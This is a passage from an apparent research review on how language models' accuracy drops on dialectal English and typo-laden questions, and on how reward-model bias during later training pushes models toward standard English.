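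| Test | Model | Standard English | African American English | Indian English | Singaporean English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Gemma 2B | 71.3 | −3.6 | −3.2 | −4.8 |
| BoolQ | Mistral 7B | 85.4 | −2.8 | −4.2 | −5.6 |
| BoolQ | GPT-4o mini | 87.7 | −1.9 | −2.3 | −3.1 |
| SciQ | Gemma 2B | 94.3 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −2.6 |
| SciQ | Mistral 7B | 96.6 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.9 |
| SciQ | GPT-4o mini | 97.7 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −1.6 |
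| MMLU | Gemma 2B | 34.1 | +0.1 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| MMLU | Mistral 7B | 61.3 | −1.8 | −1.9 | −2.8 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o mini | 71.5 | −2.3 | −2.7 | −2.8 |

Most of the drops are between one and five points. Pan and colleagues emphasise larger ones, of up to about 20 points, which they get by counting only the questions a model answered correctly in standard English. On that measure the standard English score is always 100, so any changed answer counts as a loss. This is misleading because it ignores questions the model gets right only in the other variety. Gemma 2B's overall accuracy on MMLU was the same in Singaporean English as in standard English, but it lost 21.6 points on this measure. The model was often guessing, and it gained about as many correct answers as it lost.

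Three grammar rules caused much of the performance loss: using "it" where standard English has "there", leaving out "be" before a noun, and replacing "you" with "y'all". On questions where one of these rules applied, that rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss. "Y'all" is common on the web, so the models had probably seen it often, though rarely in an exam question. The researchers applied these rules wherever they could, which is more often than many speakers would.

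Tests that use artificial dialect may understate the problem. Pan and colleagues cite research by Lin and colleagues (2025) that found larger drops in performance when people wrote the African American English themselves. Asking a model to translate such questions into standard English first still left significant gaps. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) describes a test built from natural conversations, in which models were consistently worse at predicting a target word in Indian English than in American English.

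A more recent paper, *Lost in the Request* (2026), tested AI agents that search a user's e-mail and act on requests. Dialect wording lowered their performance on all three benchmarks, and the loss remained when the agent had retrieved the right evidence. Choosing a stronger model did not solve the problem. In the two systems where the researchers ran all three of their models, the model that did best on ordinary requests also had results that changed significantly in the most conditions.

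### Misspelled questions

Researchers can add typing errors to any test automatically, and they have tested many recent models this way. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), heavy keyboard errors in French questions lowered six models' accuracy by 0.89 to 4.02 points. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their answer probabilities were not always more stable.

Leading commercial models have the same weakness. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and spacing changes lowered even the largest models' scores by several points. Claude Opus 4.5 was about as sensitive to them as open models, and GPT-5, set to do minimal reasoning, had the largest declines. More reasoning may not help. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared two modes of GPT-5.4 that were almost equally accurate on clean questions. When the questions contained keyboard errors, the reasoning mode lost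 14.7 points, the most of any leading system tested. The samples had only 100 items, so this is weak support for the paper's conclusion that reasoning amplifies the effect of errors.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on recognising what a user wants. Qwen2 7B was the most accurate on clean requests, but typos reduced its accuracy nearly nine times as much as they did for Qwen2.5 7B, a later model of the same size. The study also reports that putting every request in lower case made no difference to any of the 28 better models. This suggests that the requests were already in lower case, so the test probably didn't measure robustness.

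Random keyboard errors are a poor substitute for informal writing because they lack the recurring spellings that a model can learn in pretraining. A model might therefore process familiar slang well even if it performs badly on typos. It might also perform well on typos but misinterpret new slang or a sentence that switches between languages.

### Why the gaps don't reveal their cause

In *LANTERN* (2026), typos lowered MMLU accuracy most in Phi-3.5-mini, by 10.6%. The paper suggests that this model saw little messy text because it trained on synthetic data and filtered web pages. This explanation is plausible and fits the filtering experiments, but Phi-3.5-mini also differs from the other models in its size, tokenizer and later training. A model that starts with a high score can also lose more accuracy than one that is close to guessing.

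The same difficulty affects any comparison between different companies' models. If Grok turned out to understand slang better than Gemini, training on posts from X might be the reason, but so might a larger model or different examples in fine-tuning. A gap in one model's performance between standard English and a dialect is easier to interpret, because the model's size and training are the same for both. Even so, the gap could have at least three causes: few people may have written in the dialect online, a filter may have removed what they wrote, or later training may have favoured standard English.

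Outsiders often can't check even the filters. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in pretraining data, had to rebuild PaLM's quality filter from its published description. It used books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, because the preferred collection was no longer available.

Testing the same model before and after its later training would help separate these causes. A gap that appears only after that training can't come from missing pretraining text alone. If the gap is there before it, the developer would still need to compare models trained with and without the filter, as the FineWeb developers did.

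### Later training that favours standard English

After pretraining, many developers train the language model to earn higher scores from a reward model, a program that scores answers according to what people are expected to prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models are biased against African American Language. When the researchers rewrote a test from White Mainstream English into African American Language, some reward models reversed their choice between two answers. Many of these reversals favoured an answer that was less helpful or more harmful. A language model trained on such scores would get less reliable feedback in conversations that use the dialect.

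Even a modest bias in the scores can nearly remove a dialect from a model's answers. In the standard theory, the training raises the reward while keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour. The ideal result is

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where y is an answer, r(y) is its reward, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model back. Suppose that two answers differ only in dialect and the standard one scores higher by 3β. Training then divides the odds of the dialect version by exp(3), or about 20. A model that would have used the dialect in 20% of such answers now uses it in 1.2%. If more dialect in pretraining had raised the original figure to 40%, the final one would still be only 3.2%.

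The way a finished chatbot writes is therefore a poor guide to its pretraining data. *DiaLLM* notes that modern models understand several varieties of English but reply to all of them in standard American English. Fine-tuning also changed LaMDA's responses markedly. When someone asked which essential oils to use for a kidney infection, the pretrained model answered "Uranium", as someone joking on a forum might. The fine-tuned model advised seeing a doctor. In the largest version, fine-tuning raised the share of responses that people judged sensible from 80% to 92%.

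### Whether the gaps shrink as models improve

Small experiments can't show whether a larger model would make informal training text unnecessary. The 11-billion-parameter T5 matched a much smaller model trained on posts, which suggested that a larger model might. Models in use provide only partial evidence, but they make this seem less likely, because far more capable systems still have weaknesses with dialect and misspelling.

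Whether stronger models are more robust to dialect also depends on how one measures the gap. On SciQ, Singaporean English lowered Gemma 2B's accuracy by 2.6 points and GPT-4o mini's by only 1.6. But GPT-4o mini had the larger relative increase in errors. Its error rate rose 70%, from 2.3% to 3.9%, while Gemma's rose 46%, from 5.7% to 8.3%. Mistral 7B was in between, at 56%. Better models made fewer mistakes in both kinds of English, but by the relative measure speakers of the dialect were no closer to equal treatment.
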